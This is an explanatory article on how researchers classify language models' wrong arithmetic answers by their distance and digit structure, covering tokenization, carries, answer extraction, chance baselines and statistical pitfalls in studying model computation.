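# Classifying wrong numerical answers by their distance and structure: what error shapes show about how language models calculate

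## What a wrong answer can reveal about how it was computed

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to continue a text piece by piece. Such models can add and multiply without having been programmed with the rules of arithmetic, but they sometimes get a sum or product wrong. A wrong answer may be close to the correct one, differ from it in a single digit, or be exactly what some faulty method would give. Researchers use this relation between the wrong and correct answers, called the error shape, as evidence of how the model calculated.

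Long addition, the method schools teach, computes 478 + 356 = 834 one column at a time, from right to left. The units give 8 + 6 = 14, so one writes 4 and carries 1. The tens give 7 + 5 + 1 = 13, so one writes 3 and carries 1, and the hundreds give 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. The column sum is a column's total including the incoming carry, and the raw sum is the total without it. From left to right, the column sums are 8, 13 and 14, and the raw sums are 7, 12 and 14. Here are six wrong answers to the same problem.

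| Wrong answer | What happened | Working |
|---|---|---|
| 831 | The total is close in size | An estimate that ends 3 too low |
| 934 | One digit differs | 9 in place of 8 in the hundreds |
| 824 | The carry from the units went missing | 8 + 6 = 14, write 4; 7 + 5 = 12, write 2, carry 1; 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 |
| 724 | No column carried | Last digits of 7, 12 and 14 |
| 71214 | Each raw sum stands in full | 7, 12 and 14 side by side |
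| 5136 | The second number slid one place to the right | 4780 + 356 |

The answers 724 and 71214 come from the same three column sums and differ only in whether the extra 1s are dropped or written down. Although 71214 is about 85 times too large, writing each sum in full explains every digit. 5136 is the correct answer to a different problem, created by misaligning the two numbers.

No such procedure stands out for 934. Correct addition would produce it if the 4 in 478 were read as a 5, and so would an error confined to the hundreds column. A calculation that tracked only the rough size of the total could well produce 831. But 831 is also just one digit off from 834, as are 934 and 824. An answer can therefore fit two error shapes at once, and how close it is to the correct total depends on whether one compares values or digits.

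### Why mistakes are informative

Wrong answers can reveal more than correct ones about how a model calculates, because different methods fail in different ways. Long addition, adding 356 to 480 and subtracting 2, and recalling the answer all give 834 for 356 + 478. A correct answer therefore doesn't show which method the model used, and neither does a high score on a thousand such problems. But a single dropped carry makes the total too low by a power of ten, such as 10 or 100, while a poor estimate can be off by 3 or 7 in either direction.

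In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) gave GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, sums of two numbers with seven to nine digits each. When the answer was longer than both numbers, the model got about 8 percent of the sums right, and in nearly every wrong answer the first three digits were correct and the fourth was wrong. The consistent position of the error, which the score alone doesn't show, led Singh and Strouse to argue that the model followed some definite procedure rather than loosely matching similar sums in its training text. The wrong digit itself varied fairly haphazardly, with a slight preference for being off by one, so the errors were much more regular in position than in value.

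Asking the model how it got its answer is a poor substitute for this kind of evidence. When Anthropic researchers asked the company's model Claude how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1. The researchers had traced the calculation inside the model and found a different method (*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, 2025).

### Tokens and the order of writing

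A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are pieces cut by a separate program called a tokenizer. Different models split numbers differently. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) compares three small open models. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B use one token per digit, so they write 834 in three steps, while Llama-3-8B puts up to three digits in a token and writes 834 in one step. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difference among larger and newer models. GPT-4o and GPT-5 group digits in threes, and token counts suggest that Claude Opus 4.1 does too, while Gemma 3 and apparently Gemini 2.5 use one token per digit.

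Tokenizers that group digits in threes usually start from the left. The number 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0, and 3529456 becomes 352, 945 and 6. Their sum, 11831536, becomes 118, 315 and 36, so its pieces do not line up with the pieces of the numbers being added. When Singh and Strouse inserted commas to make the grouping run from the right, as in 8,302,080, GPT-3.5's accuracy on their 90 test sums rose from 75.6 to 97.8 percent.

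The order in which a model writes the digits matters as much as how the number is split into tokens. The model writes the leading token first and cannot go back to change it, whereas long addition starts from the units. In 478 + 356, a model with single-digit tokens has to write the 8 before the 3 and the 4, but 8 is right only because the tens column carries. Here the tens digits are enough to determine the carry, since 7 + 5 is already 12, whatever the units add up to.

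Baeumel and colleagues use a harder case, 147 + 255 = 402. The tens digits, 4 and 5, sum to 9, so that column carries only if it receives a 1 from the units. It does, because 7 + 5 = 12, so the first digit of the answer is 4. A calculation that used only the hundreds and tens digits could just as well produce a 3. In the addition of two numbers, the digits in a column sum to between 0 and 18, and 9 is the only sum for which the carry depends on the column to the right. If several adjacent columns each sum to 9, the leading digit can depend on a column many places to the right.

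There is some direct evidence that models do not compute that far ahead. Baeumel and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict the upcoming digits from the internal states of Mistral and Gemma as each model wrote the hundreds digit. The classifiers identified the units digit less than 24 percent of the time, compared with about 10 percent for random guessing. They did notably better on the tens digit.

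Writing the units digit first would remove most of the difficulty. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026), a study of models that can fill in an answer's digits in other orders, explains that the digit just written, together with the two digits above it, then shows whether the column carried. If those two digits sum to 9, a 0 in the answer means a carry came in and went on to the next column, and a 9 means there was no carry.

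With three-digit tokens, a model writes all of 834 in one step, so it must have all three digits ready together. In a longer sum, the first group of three still depends on carries from groups the model has not yet written. This constraint applies when a model answers straight away. A model that first writes out its working can add the columns from the right, and one with a programming tool can have a program do the addition. Gemini 2.5 Pro usually ran a short program when Bie and colleagues allowed it to, and its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from miscopying the result. These errors don't show how the model adds unaided.

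### Two pictures of the computation

A magnitude heuristic estimates roughly how large the answer is without working out each digit. To add 478 and 356, it treats them as a little under 500 and a little over 350, and gives an estimate in the 800s. A digitwise algorithm produces each digit from the digits in its column and any carry, as long addition does, without estimating the total.

If a model relies on a magnitude heuristic, its wrong answers should cluster around the correct value, and misses of exactly 10 or 100 should be no more common than other misses of similar size. Such a heuristic could produce 831 but not 71214.

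If a model works digit by digit, an error should stay in the column where it occurs unless a carry spreads it. Answers that are off by exactly 10, 100 or 200 should then be common, and errors in the hundreds could be as common as errors in the units. The wrong answers 934 and 824 both fit this pattern.

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, describe the same contrast as one between "value space" and "digit space". In their example, 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, noise in a stored quantity would lead to answers like 831 or 834, while a fault in one digit would lead to 633 or 823. They report that models are more likely to make the second kind of error. They also suggest that a network might come to favour digits because small disturbances are less likely to change them. A 1 percent disturbance turns 120 into 121 if the network stores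 a single quantity, but it is too small to change any digit stored separately.

Trained networks show signs of both kinds of computation. In *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026), a model judged which of two three-digit numbers was larger. After 8,192 examples, it was right 97 percent of the time when one number was half the other, but only 68 percent when they differed by a fifteenth. Accuracy fell in the same way, from 93 to 62 percent, when the model judged whether the sum of two numbers exceeded a third number. People, including preschool children, also show this dependence on ratio, and psychologists take it as the mark of an approximate sense of number. However, both tasks were comparisons, and a model can have an approximate sense of size but make little use of it when writing out an exact total.

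The evidence for the digitwise algorithm comes from inside much smaller networks. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) examines small transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, that had learned to add and subtract. For each column, the network computes whether the digits there produce a carry, and later steps resolve carries that run through several columns. Changing only the deciding carry in the network's internal state changed exactly the answer digit that depended on it. This is strong evidence that those networks use the digitwise algorithm, but a general language model, which has much else to learn, may use a different method.

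A model may also combine the two. When Claude added 36 and 59, Anthropic's researchers found one path that approximated the total and another that determined the last digit. The first put the sum near 92 and the second gave a final 5, so the answer was 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5. Suppose a model adds 478 and 356 this way and its rough estimate is 826. It would then answer 824, the nearest number ending in 4. That is the same answer a lost carry would give, even though this model never carried anything.

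The mixture can be even finer. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how Llama-3-8B and three other models do arithmetic and concluded that they use a "bag of heuristics". Single neurons respond to simple properties of a problem, and many of them slightly raise the score of the answers that fit. For 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and others respond to different patterns, such as an even first number or a particular remainder. No single rule produces 158, but together they raise its score above those of other answers. When Nikankin and colleagues silenced all the neurons belonging to one rule, accuracy on the problems that the rule covers dropped on average by 29 points out of 95. The model's failures seemed to occur because the rules raised the correct answer's score too little, and the researchers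 found no sign that fewer rules applied to the failed problems.

A bag of heuristics may be more like long addition than it sounds. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that a neuron for results from 900 to 999 belongs to the group of neurons that handles the hundreds digit, and a neuron for even results belongs to the group that handles the units. Responding to results from 900 to 999 is the same as responding to a 9 in the hundreds place. A range like 150 to 180 is harder to describe in terms of a single digit, and the paper calls these findings preliminary.

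### Slips and faulty procedures

A slip is an occasional failure to carry out a procedure that the person or model otherwise follows correctly. A faulty procedure, or bug, is a repeatable but incorrect method, so its specific wrong answer to each problem can be predicted. The idea of a bug comes from research on schoolchildren. In *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, Brown and Burton (1978) wanted a computer to explain why a pupil makes a mistake as well as to spot it. Brown and Van Lehn later tried to predict which bugs pupils would develop.

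Adding each column without carrying gives 724 for 478 + 356, where the correct answer is 834, and 315 for 267 + 158, where the correct answer is 425. It gives the correct answer, 777, for 321 + 456, because no column there reaches 10. We can therefore predict the procedure's answer to every addition problem, including those it gets right. If a model answers 724 to the first problem and 425 to the second, it does not follow this procedure consistently.

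A slip in a language model is a fault that appears on some problems but not on others that need the same step. The word doesn't imply a lapse of attention. An answer of 824 could be a slip in which the model lost one carry on one occasion. It could also come from a procedure that ignores every carry out of the units column, which would give 415 for 267 + 158. Telling the two apart requires the model's answers to more sums.

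## Collecting wrong answers, measuring them and working out what chance would give

Telling a slip from a bug requires many wrong answers from the same model, and models make too few mistakes on easy problems. *Number Cookbook* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o on adding whole numbers in four ranges of length. It got nearly every sum right in the shortest range and about 15 percent in the longest. Adding more numbers at once also produces more errors. Levy and Geva had Llama-3-8B add seven numbers at a time, which it did correctly about half the time, but they used fifteen numbers per sum for GPT-4o because it made so few mistakes on simpler ones. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combined the two methods by giving the small open model Qwen3-4B 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers each.

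How researchers make a problem harder also affects which errors are possible. When a model adds two numbers, a column can carry only 0 or 1. With three numbers it can carry up to 2, and with seven up to 6, so a carry can go wrong in more ways. When Levy and Geva gave GPT-4o longer numbers rather than more numbers, errors by multiples of 100 and 1,000 appeared alongside those by multiples of 10.

Problems can also be too hard. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models 16,991 multiplications. Gemma-4-E2B got 40 percent of the products right when both numbers had two digits, but only 0.8 percent when one had three digits and the other four. The researchers suspected that it was almost guessing on the larger problems. Guesses reveal little about a model's method. A success rate nearer 50 percent is more useful, because there are still many errors to study and the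 model evidently has some way of getting answers right.

The mix of problems matters as well. Bie and colleagues used 100 random sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits, always with two numbers of equal length. In Yang and colleagues' problems, one number can have as few as half the digits of the other, so the model often has to line up numbers of unequal length. *Benford's Curse* (Shao, Lu and Yang, 2025) instead uses problems whose correct answers, taken together, contain every digit from 0 to 9 equally often, so if a model writes too many 1s, the problems can't be the reason.

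### Asking for the answer alone

The prompt should ask for only the answer. Bie and colleagues asked "What is A + B? Write just the answer." Bolton and colleagues gave their models only the two numbers, a multiplication sign and an equals sign, and let them continue the text. Yang and colleagues told their models to return the number directly and gave them no tools.

Such a prompt does not settle whether the model reasoned first. A model produces each token in one pass through its network. If it answers 834 at once as a single three-digit token, the final step of the calculation took place in that pass, without written working. If it first writes out its working, each line becomes input to later passes, and the error may have occurred in any of them or in copying the final result. Many current models write this working in separate text before the visible reply. Bie and colleagues included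 such reasoning models in their study, so a carry missing from one of their answers may have been lost in working that the reply doesn't show.

Researchers can often turn this working off, but the setting differs between model families. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026), which covers multiple-choice questions, lists a different setting for each of the DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax families, and a 48-token limit on replies. A collection of wrong answers should record this setting for every answer, along with the exact model version, the prompt and the token limit.

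*The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) examines what happens when researchers interrupt a model's reasoning and demand an answer. In 11 percent of the failures, the answer had the right magnitude but the wrong sign or parity (odd instead of even, or the reverse), or was off by one. The paper suggests that the interruption disrupts bookkeeping, such as counting steps. Near misses collected this way may therefore reflect the interruption more than the model's usual arithmetic, so they belong in a separate data set.

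### One answer or many

At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so it gives one answer per problem. Sampling picks a token at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens more or less common. Bolton and colleagues used greedy decoding.

Greedy decoding is a good choice for a first collection of wrong answers because random sampling can add errors of its own. Suppose a model gives the correct digit a 97 percent probability at each of the eight places in an answer, and a wrong digit does not affect the later ones. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable digit, so it gets the whole answer right. Sampling gets the answer wrong about 22 percent of the time, since 0.97⁸ is about 0.78. About nine in ten of those wrong answers have exactly one wrong digit. They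 would look like the result of a faulty digit-by-digit algorithm, even though the model gave the correct digit the highest probability at every place.

Repeated sampling can also measure how consistently a model gives the same wrong answer. If it answers 824 to 478 + 356 in 45 of 50 samples, it has a stable tendency towards that answer, as we would expect from a bug. If it gives the correct answer, 834, in 30 samples and many different numbers in the other 20, the errors look more like slips. A single random sample can't show this difference. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) compares greedy decoding with 50 samples per prompt on standard tests and finds that scores from one random sample are unstable. Even a modest number of samples gave a better estimate of the probability of a correct answer than greedy decoding.

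*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that even greedy decoding can give different outputs on different runs, because computers calculate with limited precision. When two digits have almost equal probability, a small rounding difference can decide which one the model writes. Wrong digits are probably common in these close cases, so it is worth running the same problems twice to see which errors recur.

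### Reading the number out of the reply

A program has to find the answer in the model's reply, and a failure at this stage can look like a mistake in arithmetic. Bolton and colleagues limited replies to 10 tokens. That is enough for a seven-digit product with two commas, even at one token per character, but probably not if the model starts with a phrase such as "The answer is". If a limit cut 11831536 off after six digits, the result would be 118315, which is a hundred times too small even though every digit the model wrote was right.

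Commas cause similar trouble. Yang and colleagues asked for answers without commas and took the first unbroken run of digits after the equals sign. If a model ignored the instruction and wrote 11,831,536, this rule would return 11. German texts may use full stops instead, as in 11.831.536. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) criticises an extraction program that treats a full stop as a decimal point in every language.

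When a reply contains several numbers, the program needs a rule for choosing one. For example, if the correct answer is 834 and the reply is "At first I get 824, but the answer is 724," a rule that takes the first number returns 824. The fallback rule in *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint* (2025) takes the last number, 724. Bie and colleagues' program removes commas and takes the number that needs the fewest digit changes to become the correct answer, so it returns 824.

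Choosing the number closest to the correct answer biases the data towards small digit distances. A random three-digit number has a 2.9 percent chance of being one digit away from a three-digit correct answer, as the calculation below shows. The chance that at least one number is a single digit away rises to 5.7 percent with two random numbers and 13.6 percent with five. The bias disappears when a reply contains only one number, as most replies should after a request for just the answer. The lenient rule is reasonable for measuring accuracy because it avoids marking a correct answer wrong over its wording, but for studying error shapes, the program should choose the number without using the correct answer.

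Replies without a usable number need their own category. Yang and colleagues score them as having every digit wrong and as being too short by the full length of the correct answer. In a study of error shapes, this would add length errors that no calculation produced. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) separates wrong answers from replies with no readable answer and from failed requests. *GEMS* (2026) describes a manual check of every reply that the scoring program marked wrong. The check separates real calculation errors from replies that reached the token limit and from correct answers that the program missed.

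Even a good extraction program can add enough false errors to distort a small collection. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports that its program had a success rate of 98.7 percent and a false positive rate of 0.9 percent in a manual check of 500 replies. Suppose a model makes 20 real errors in 1,000 answers and the program misreads 9 of the correct ones. Then nearly a third of the 29 apparent errors come from the program rather than the model's arithmetic.

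### Measuring the distance

The signed error is the model's answer minus the correct answer. If the model writes 824 when the correct answer is 834, the signed error is −10. The sign helps distinguish a lost carry, which makes the total too low, from an extra carry, which makes it too high.

Bolton and colleagues define the relative error as the absolute difference divided by the correct answer. By this measure, a miss of 10 is much more serious for 834 than for 11831536. However, it treats low and high answers differently, because an answer that is too low can't have a relative error above 100 percent unless it is negative. If the correct answer is 834, an answer of 83 has a relative error of 90 percent and an answer of 8340 has one of 900 percent, even though both are off by a factor of about ten. The ratio of the model's answer to the correct one is about 0.1 in the first case and 10 in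 the second. A ratio close to either value often means the model lost or added a digit.

Digit distance is the number of digit changes needed to turn the wrong answer into the correct one. The usual measure is edit distance, which counts each replaced, inserted or deleted digit as one change. Yang and colleagues instead use digit match, which lines whole numbers up at the units and calculates the share of the correct answer's digits that the model got right. The two measures can disagree sharply. If the correct answer is 8357 and the model writes 835, the edit distance is 1, because adding a 7 at the end corrects it. The digit match is zero, because none of the digits match when the numbers are lined up at the units.

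Digit match ignores extra digits at the front of a whole number, so 724, 71214 and 5136 all get the same score against 834, with one of the three digits right. The length difference, the number of digits in the model's answer minus the number in the correct one, distinguishes them. Yang and colleagues report its absolute value. Both measures are still used, for example in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026).

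The position of the first wrong digit, counted from the left, shows where the answer starts to go wrong. The model writes digits in that order, so the first wrong digit is the easiest to interpret, because any later one may be a consequence of it. When totals vary in length, the same position can refer to different columns, so a study should report the column as well. Wen and colleagues, for example, number the positions from the left, starting at 0. The sum of three ten-digit numbers can have ten or eleven digits, so position 4 is the hundred-thousands column in a ten-digit total and the millions column in an eleven-digit one.

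Comparing the remainders of a wrong answer and the correct one shows whether part of the wrong answer is right. The remainder modulo 10 is what is left after dividing by 10, which for a positive whole number is its units digit. The remainder modulo 2 is 0 for an even number and 1 for an odd one. A wrong answer has the same remainder modulo 10 as the correct one exactly when the signed error is a multiple of 10.

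The table below gives scores for the six wrong answers to 478 + 356. The correct answer, 834, leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 2 and 4 when divided by 10.

| Measure | 831 | 934 | 824 | 724 | 71214 | 5136 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed error | −3 | +100 | −10 | −110 | +70,380 | +4,302 |
| Relative error | 0.36% | 12.0% | 1.2% | 13.2% | 8,439% | 516% |
| Ratio to correct answer | 0.996 | 1.120 | 0.988 | 0.868 | 85.4 | 6.16 |
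| Digit distance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| First wrong digit, from the left | 3rd | 1st | 2nd | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| Length difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2 | +1 |
| Remainder modulo 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remainder modulo 10 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The answer 831 has the smallest relative error, but it is the only one that is odd when it should be even. It has the same digit distance as 934, whose signed error is 33 times as large. The answer 71214 has the largest error by value and by digit distance, but its units digit is correct.

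The median relative error of the six answers is 12.6 percent, but the average is about 1,500 percent, almost entirely because of the answer 71214. Bie and colleagues found that some models frequently gave answers much longer than the correct one, sometimes thousands of digits long. A few such answers can make an average meaningless, so the median is the safer summary.

A wrong answer can be close to the correct one in value but far from it in digits, or the reverse. If the correct answer is 1000 and the model writes 999, the signed error is −1 and the relative error is 0.1 percent, but the two numbers share no digits and the digit distance is 4. If the model writes 9000 instead, the digit distance is only 1, but the relative error is 800 percent. Which answer counts as the larger error therefore depends on the measure a study uses.

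### What an even draw would give

Some wrong answers will resemble the correct one by accident. The chance baseline is how often an error shape would appear if wrong answers were not related to the correct answer in that way. The simplest baseline assumes that all wrong answers of a given length are equally likely. If the correct answer has three digits, a wrong three-digit answer is then equally likely to be any of the other 899 numbers from 100 to 999.

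Changing one digit of a correct three-digit answer can produce 26 other three-digit numbers. The units and tens digits each have 9 alternatives, and the hundreds digit has 8 because it can't be 0. These 26 numbers are 2.9 percent of the 899 possible wrong three-digit answers.

Three-digit numbers that share the correct answer's units digit can have any of 9 hundreds digits and any of 10 tens digits, which makes 90 numbers. One of these is the correct answer, so 89 of the 899 wrong three-digit answers, or 9.9 percent, have the correct units digit.

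At most 20 of the 899 possible wrong answers, or 2.2 percent, lie within 10 of the correct answer, 10 on each side. There are fewer when the correct answer is near either end of the range. If the correct answer is 103, there are only 13, with 3 below it and 10 above.

The same reasoning gives baselines for other lengths.

| Digits in the correct answer | One digit changed | Same units digit | Within 10, at most |
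|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17/89 (19.1%) | 8/89 (9.0%) | 20/89 (22.5%) |
| 3 | 26/899 (2.9%) | 89/899 (9.9%) | 20/899 (2.2%) |
| 4 | 35/8,999 (0.39%) | 899/8,999 (10.0%) | 20/8,999 (0.22%) |
| 5 | 44/89,999 (0.05%) | 8,999/89,999 (10.0%) | 20/89,999 (0.02%) |

If a fifth of a model's wrong answers have only one wrong digit, that is about what chance would give for two-digit answers, but about fifty times the chance rate for four-digit ones. If a fifth have the correct units digit, that is about twice the chance rate at either length. Researchers should therefore calculate the chance rate for each answer length before combining results.

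A cutoff in relative error needs a separate chance baseline for each problem, even when the answers all have the same number of digits. If the correct answer is 834, 16 other whole numbers lie within 1 percent of it, which is 1.8 percent of the 899 possible wrong three-digit answers. If it is 150, only 149 and 151 lie within 1 percent, which is 0.2 percent of the possible wrong answers.

The baseline also depends on which alternative explanation is being tested. Suppose a model uses only a magnitude heuristic and its wrong answers fall evenly within 10 of 834. Of its 20 possible wrong answers, 11 differ from 834 in exactly one digit: nine with a different units digit, plus 824 and 844. On average, 55 percent of this model's errors would be single-digit substitutions, although it never works with separate digits. A rate far above 2.9 percent therefore rules out an even draw but not a magnitude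 heuristic. Substitutions in the hundreds column are better evidence against this heuristic, because it cannot produce 934.

### A baseline from the model's own mistakes

Picking numbers of the right length uniformly at random is a weak baseline because a model that can add at all does not spread its wrong answers evenly over those numbers. Most of its wrong answers may be close in size to the correct answer, which would make them more likely to share its leading digit.

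Models also write some digits more often than others. In many collections of real-world numbers, the first digit follows Benford's law: it is d with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d), or about 30 percent for 1 and less than 5 percent for 9. Shao and colleagues found a similar skew towards small digits in a large body of training text and in the answers of open models, even though the correct answers to their test problems used all ten digits equally often. The digit 1 often made up more than 12 percent of the digits Mistral-7B wrote, compared with 10 percent for an even spread, and the model wrote 8 and 9 much less often. The first wrong digits in its answers were skewed even more strongly towards small values.

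Three quarters of the products of two random integers are even, so a model that had learned only to end its answers in an even digit would often get the parity right. Bolton and colleagues therefore calculated their parity baseline from the digits the model wrote.

A more general solution is to shuffle the model's own wrong answers among problems of similar size. This preserves the answers' lengths and how often each digit appears, but breaks their link to the original problems.

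1. Group the failed problems by operation, by the lengths of the numbers and by the approximate size of the correct answer.
2. Within each group, assign the wrong answers to the problems at random. If a number happens to be the correct answer to its new problem, draw again.
3. Count how many of the new pairs have the error shape in question.
4. Repeat the shuffle, for example 1,000 times, and compare the actual count with the results.

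If only 3 of the 1,000 shuffles produce as many single-digit substitutions as the model did, accidental resemblance is an unlikely explanation.

Here is a small group of four sums in which the model's answer is always 10 too low.

| Correct answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| 834 | 824 |
| 812 | 802 |
| 876 | 866 |
| 851 | 841 |

All four wrong answers are within 10 percent of the correct one, but this shows only that the model put its answers in the 800s, not that it estimated well. An even draw would land that close to 834 only 18 percent of the time. However, pairing each wrong answer with the other three problems in the group gives 12 shuffled pairs, and all of them are also within 10 percent. Shuffling does not reproduce the single-digit substitutions, because all four real pairs differ in exactly one digit and none of the shuffled pairs do. A real study would need far more than four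 errors, but the calculation would be the same.

The result depends on how wide the groups are. If a group contains answers from 100 to 999, a model needs only a rough sense of size to beat the baseline. If all the correct answers in a group are within 10 of each other, a shuffled answer will be almost as close as the original, so the test can't detect near misses. It is sensible to try several widths and report all the results. If the extraction program favours numbers close to the correct answer, researchers also need to rerun it on the full replies after each shuffle, because otherwise the bias favours only the real answers.

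### Sample size and dependence

The number of errors matters more than the number of problems. A model with 95 percent accuracy makes about 50 errors on 1,000 problems. Suppose its answers have three digits and 5 of the 50 errors are single-digit substitutions. An even draw would produce 1 or 2 substitutions on average, and 5 or more only about 1.5 percent of the time. The true substitution rate is therefore probably above the baseline, but a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 4 to 21 percent, which is too wide to show how far above.

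Splitting the errors by column or length leaves fewer in each group. Bolton and colleagues had 3,542 wrong tens digits from the model Qwen3.5-2B, but far less evidence for the highest columns, because only the largest products reach them. In Bie and colleagues' design, a model with 90 percent accuracy at a given length would make only 10 errors there.

The errors may also depend on one another. If a model shifts one number a place to the left and gets eight digits wrong as a result, counting eight errors counts one mistake eight times. A missed carry can also change several digits. Bolton and colleagues used a binomial test, which treats each wrong digit as an independent event. They noted that this assumption doesn't strictly hold, because each digit depends on the ones the model has already written, and described their p-values as indicative rather than exact. Using only the first wrong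 digit of each answer avoids much of the problem.

Repeated samples of one problem raise the same difficulty. If a model answers 824 to 478 + 356 in 45 of 50 samples, the result is strong evidence about this sum but tells us very little about addition in general. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing test results, cites work by Miller on standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an estimate. Calculations that allow for repeated samples can give standard errors more than three times as large as those that treat every sample as independent. Tripling the standard error makes an estimate only as precise as one from a ninth as many independent answers. Researchers who shuffle or resample such data should therefore keep all the answers to a problem together.

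Errors on related problems can also be dependent, though less strongly. Bolton and colleagues' set contains all 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so 47 × 83 and 83 × 47 both appear. A model that gets one of them wrong may well make the same mistake on the other.

### Choosing the classes in advance

Anyone who looks through enough errors will find some pattern. Suppose a researcher tests 20 error shapes, each with a 5 percent chance of appearing significant by accident. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one appears significant is 64 percent. Comparing errors against a long list of faulty procedures has the same problem, since each procedure adds another chance of an accidental match.

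The best protection against mistaking chance for a pattern is to define the classes before collecting the errors, including any cutoffs, such as how close a near miss has to be. Researchers looking for new shapes can search for them in half of the problems and test them on the other half. Testing them on another model is a stricter check because it also shows whether the pattern extends beyond the first model.

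Bolton and colleagues tested whether multiplication errors cluster where a carry is nearly undecided, as Wen and colleagues had found for addition. They found no such pattern, but wrong digits in Qwen3.5-2B's answers tended to have the right parity. This is unlikely to be chance, because the model made thousands of errors and the difference from the baseline was large. The parity pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent from the Llama and Gemma models, so it does not hold for small language models in general.

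A wrong answer can fit several classes, so the classification needs a rule for overlaps. The answer 824 for 478 + 356 is a near miss, a single-digit substitution and the result of a lost carry. If a program assigns each answer to the first class it fits, the order of the tests decides where 824 goes. Bie and colleagues used a fixed order and measured the overlap. Of the 17,971 answers that fitted at least one of their two main classes, shifted numbers and wrong carries, only 543 (about 3 percent) fitted both. Most of their sums were long, which makes accidental overlap rare. With three-digit answers, it is safer to record every class that an answer fits, because overlap is more common. For example, more than half of the numbers within 10 of 834 differ from it in only one digit.

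## Near misses in magnitude

An answer of 831 to 478 + 356 is only 3 below the correct total, so the model may have estimated the total and come out slightly low. Testing this explanation requires working out which wrong answers a magnitude heuristic alone would produce, and then checking whether other methods would produce the same ones.

### What an estimate alone would produce

If a model is estimating, its signed errors should form a smooth hump around zero. A researcher can test this by counting the errors of each exact size. The number of misses by 10 should be about the average of the numbers of misses by 9 and by 11. If a model misses by 10 on forty problems but by 9 and by 11 on only two each, estimation alone can't explain its errors. The hump may sit slightly above or below zero if the model tends to guess high or low, so a small bias does not count against estimation.

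The last digits of the wrong answers should be close to random. If the errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20, about 8 percent of the wrong answers would have the correct units digit, close to the 10 percent expected by chance, and about half would have the correct parity. A surplus of correct units digits and a surplus of misses by multiples of 10 should count as one finding.

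Errors may also grow with the answer. If a model's estimates of size depend on ratios, as in the comparison tasks described earlier, its noise should be roughly proportional to the number. With 1 percent noise, a typical miss is about 8 when the answer is 834 and about 83 when it is 8,340. But digitwise errors also grow, because longer answers have more high columns that can be wrong, so it is fairer to compare answers of the same length. Proportional noise would make misses on answers between 8,000 and 8,999 more than five times as large, on average, as misses on answers between 1,000 and 1,999, whereas a wrong tens digit changes the total by 10 to 90 in either range. A lack of growth doesn't rule out estimation, since the noise could have a fixed width.

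An estimate rounded to the nearest whole number is correct only if it lands within half a unit of the answer. If the estimate's error has a standard deviation of 8, that happens about 5 percent of the time. To be right 80 percent of the time, a model would need a standard deviation of about 0.4, and more than 99 percent of its wrong answers would be off by exactly 1. So a model that gets 80 percent of sums right but typically misses the rest by 10 can't be relying on one noisy estimate throughout. It could still estimate on some problems and use another method on the others.

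### Waves for size and waves for the last digit

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) give an early account of how a model might combine a rough size with exact digits in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They further trained GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, to add two numbers, each up to 260. It then got 99.7 percent of new sums right. Every answer was a single token, so the model chose it by scoring each number from 0 to 520.

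Fourier analysis rewrites such a list of scores as a sum of waves, each repeating after a fixed distance called its period. A wave with a period of 2 can raise the scores of all even numbers, and one with a period of 10 can raise the scores of all numbers that share a units digit. A wave with a period of 520 has a single broad peak, so it raises the scores of numbers of roughly the right size. The longer a wave's period, the lower its frequency. Zhou and colleagues classed waves with periods up to about 10 as high-frequency and the rest as low-frequency.

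In their example, 15 + 93 = 108, a wave with a period of 10 is equally high at 98, 108 and 118. The long waves have to separate these numbers, and they do so only weakly. A wave with a period of 520 that peaks at 108 still has 99.3 percent of its maximum height at 118, but only 35 percent at 208. It therefore separates 108 from 208 much better than from 118. If it peaked at 114 instead, it would be higher at 118 than at 108. The trained model has several long waves, which help to narrow the choice, and the five strongest waves of all periods were together enough to give 108.

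Zhou and colleagues tested this account by removing waves from the two kinds of module in each layer. Attention modules bring in information from other tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each token separately. The table shows how many sums the model still got right.

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-period | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short-period | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

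The MLPs evidently supplied most of the information about size, and the attention modules supplied much of the information about the last digit. Without long waves in the MLPs, the wrong answers were off by multiples of 10, such as 10, 50 or 100, so their units digit was still correct. Without short waves in attention, every error was smaller than 6. In this network, an answer 3 too high therefore points to a fault in the last-digit part, while an answer 10 too high points to a fault in the size part. Relative error alone would rank the first answer as the better estimate but would not distinguish between these faults.

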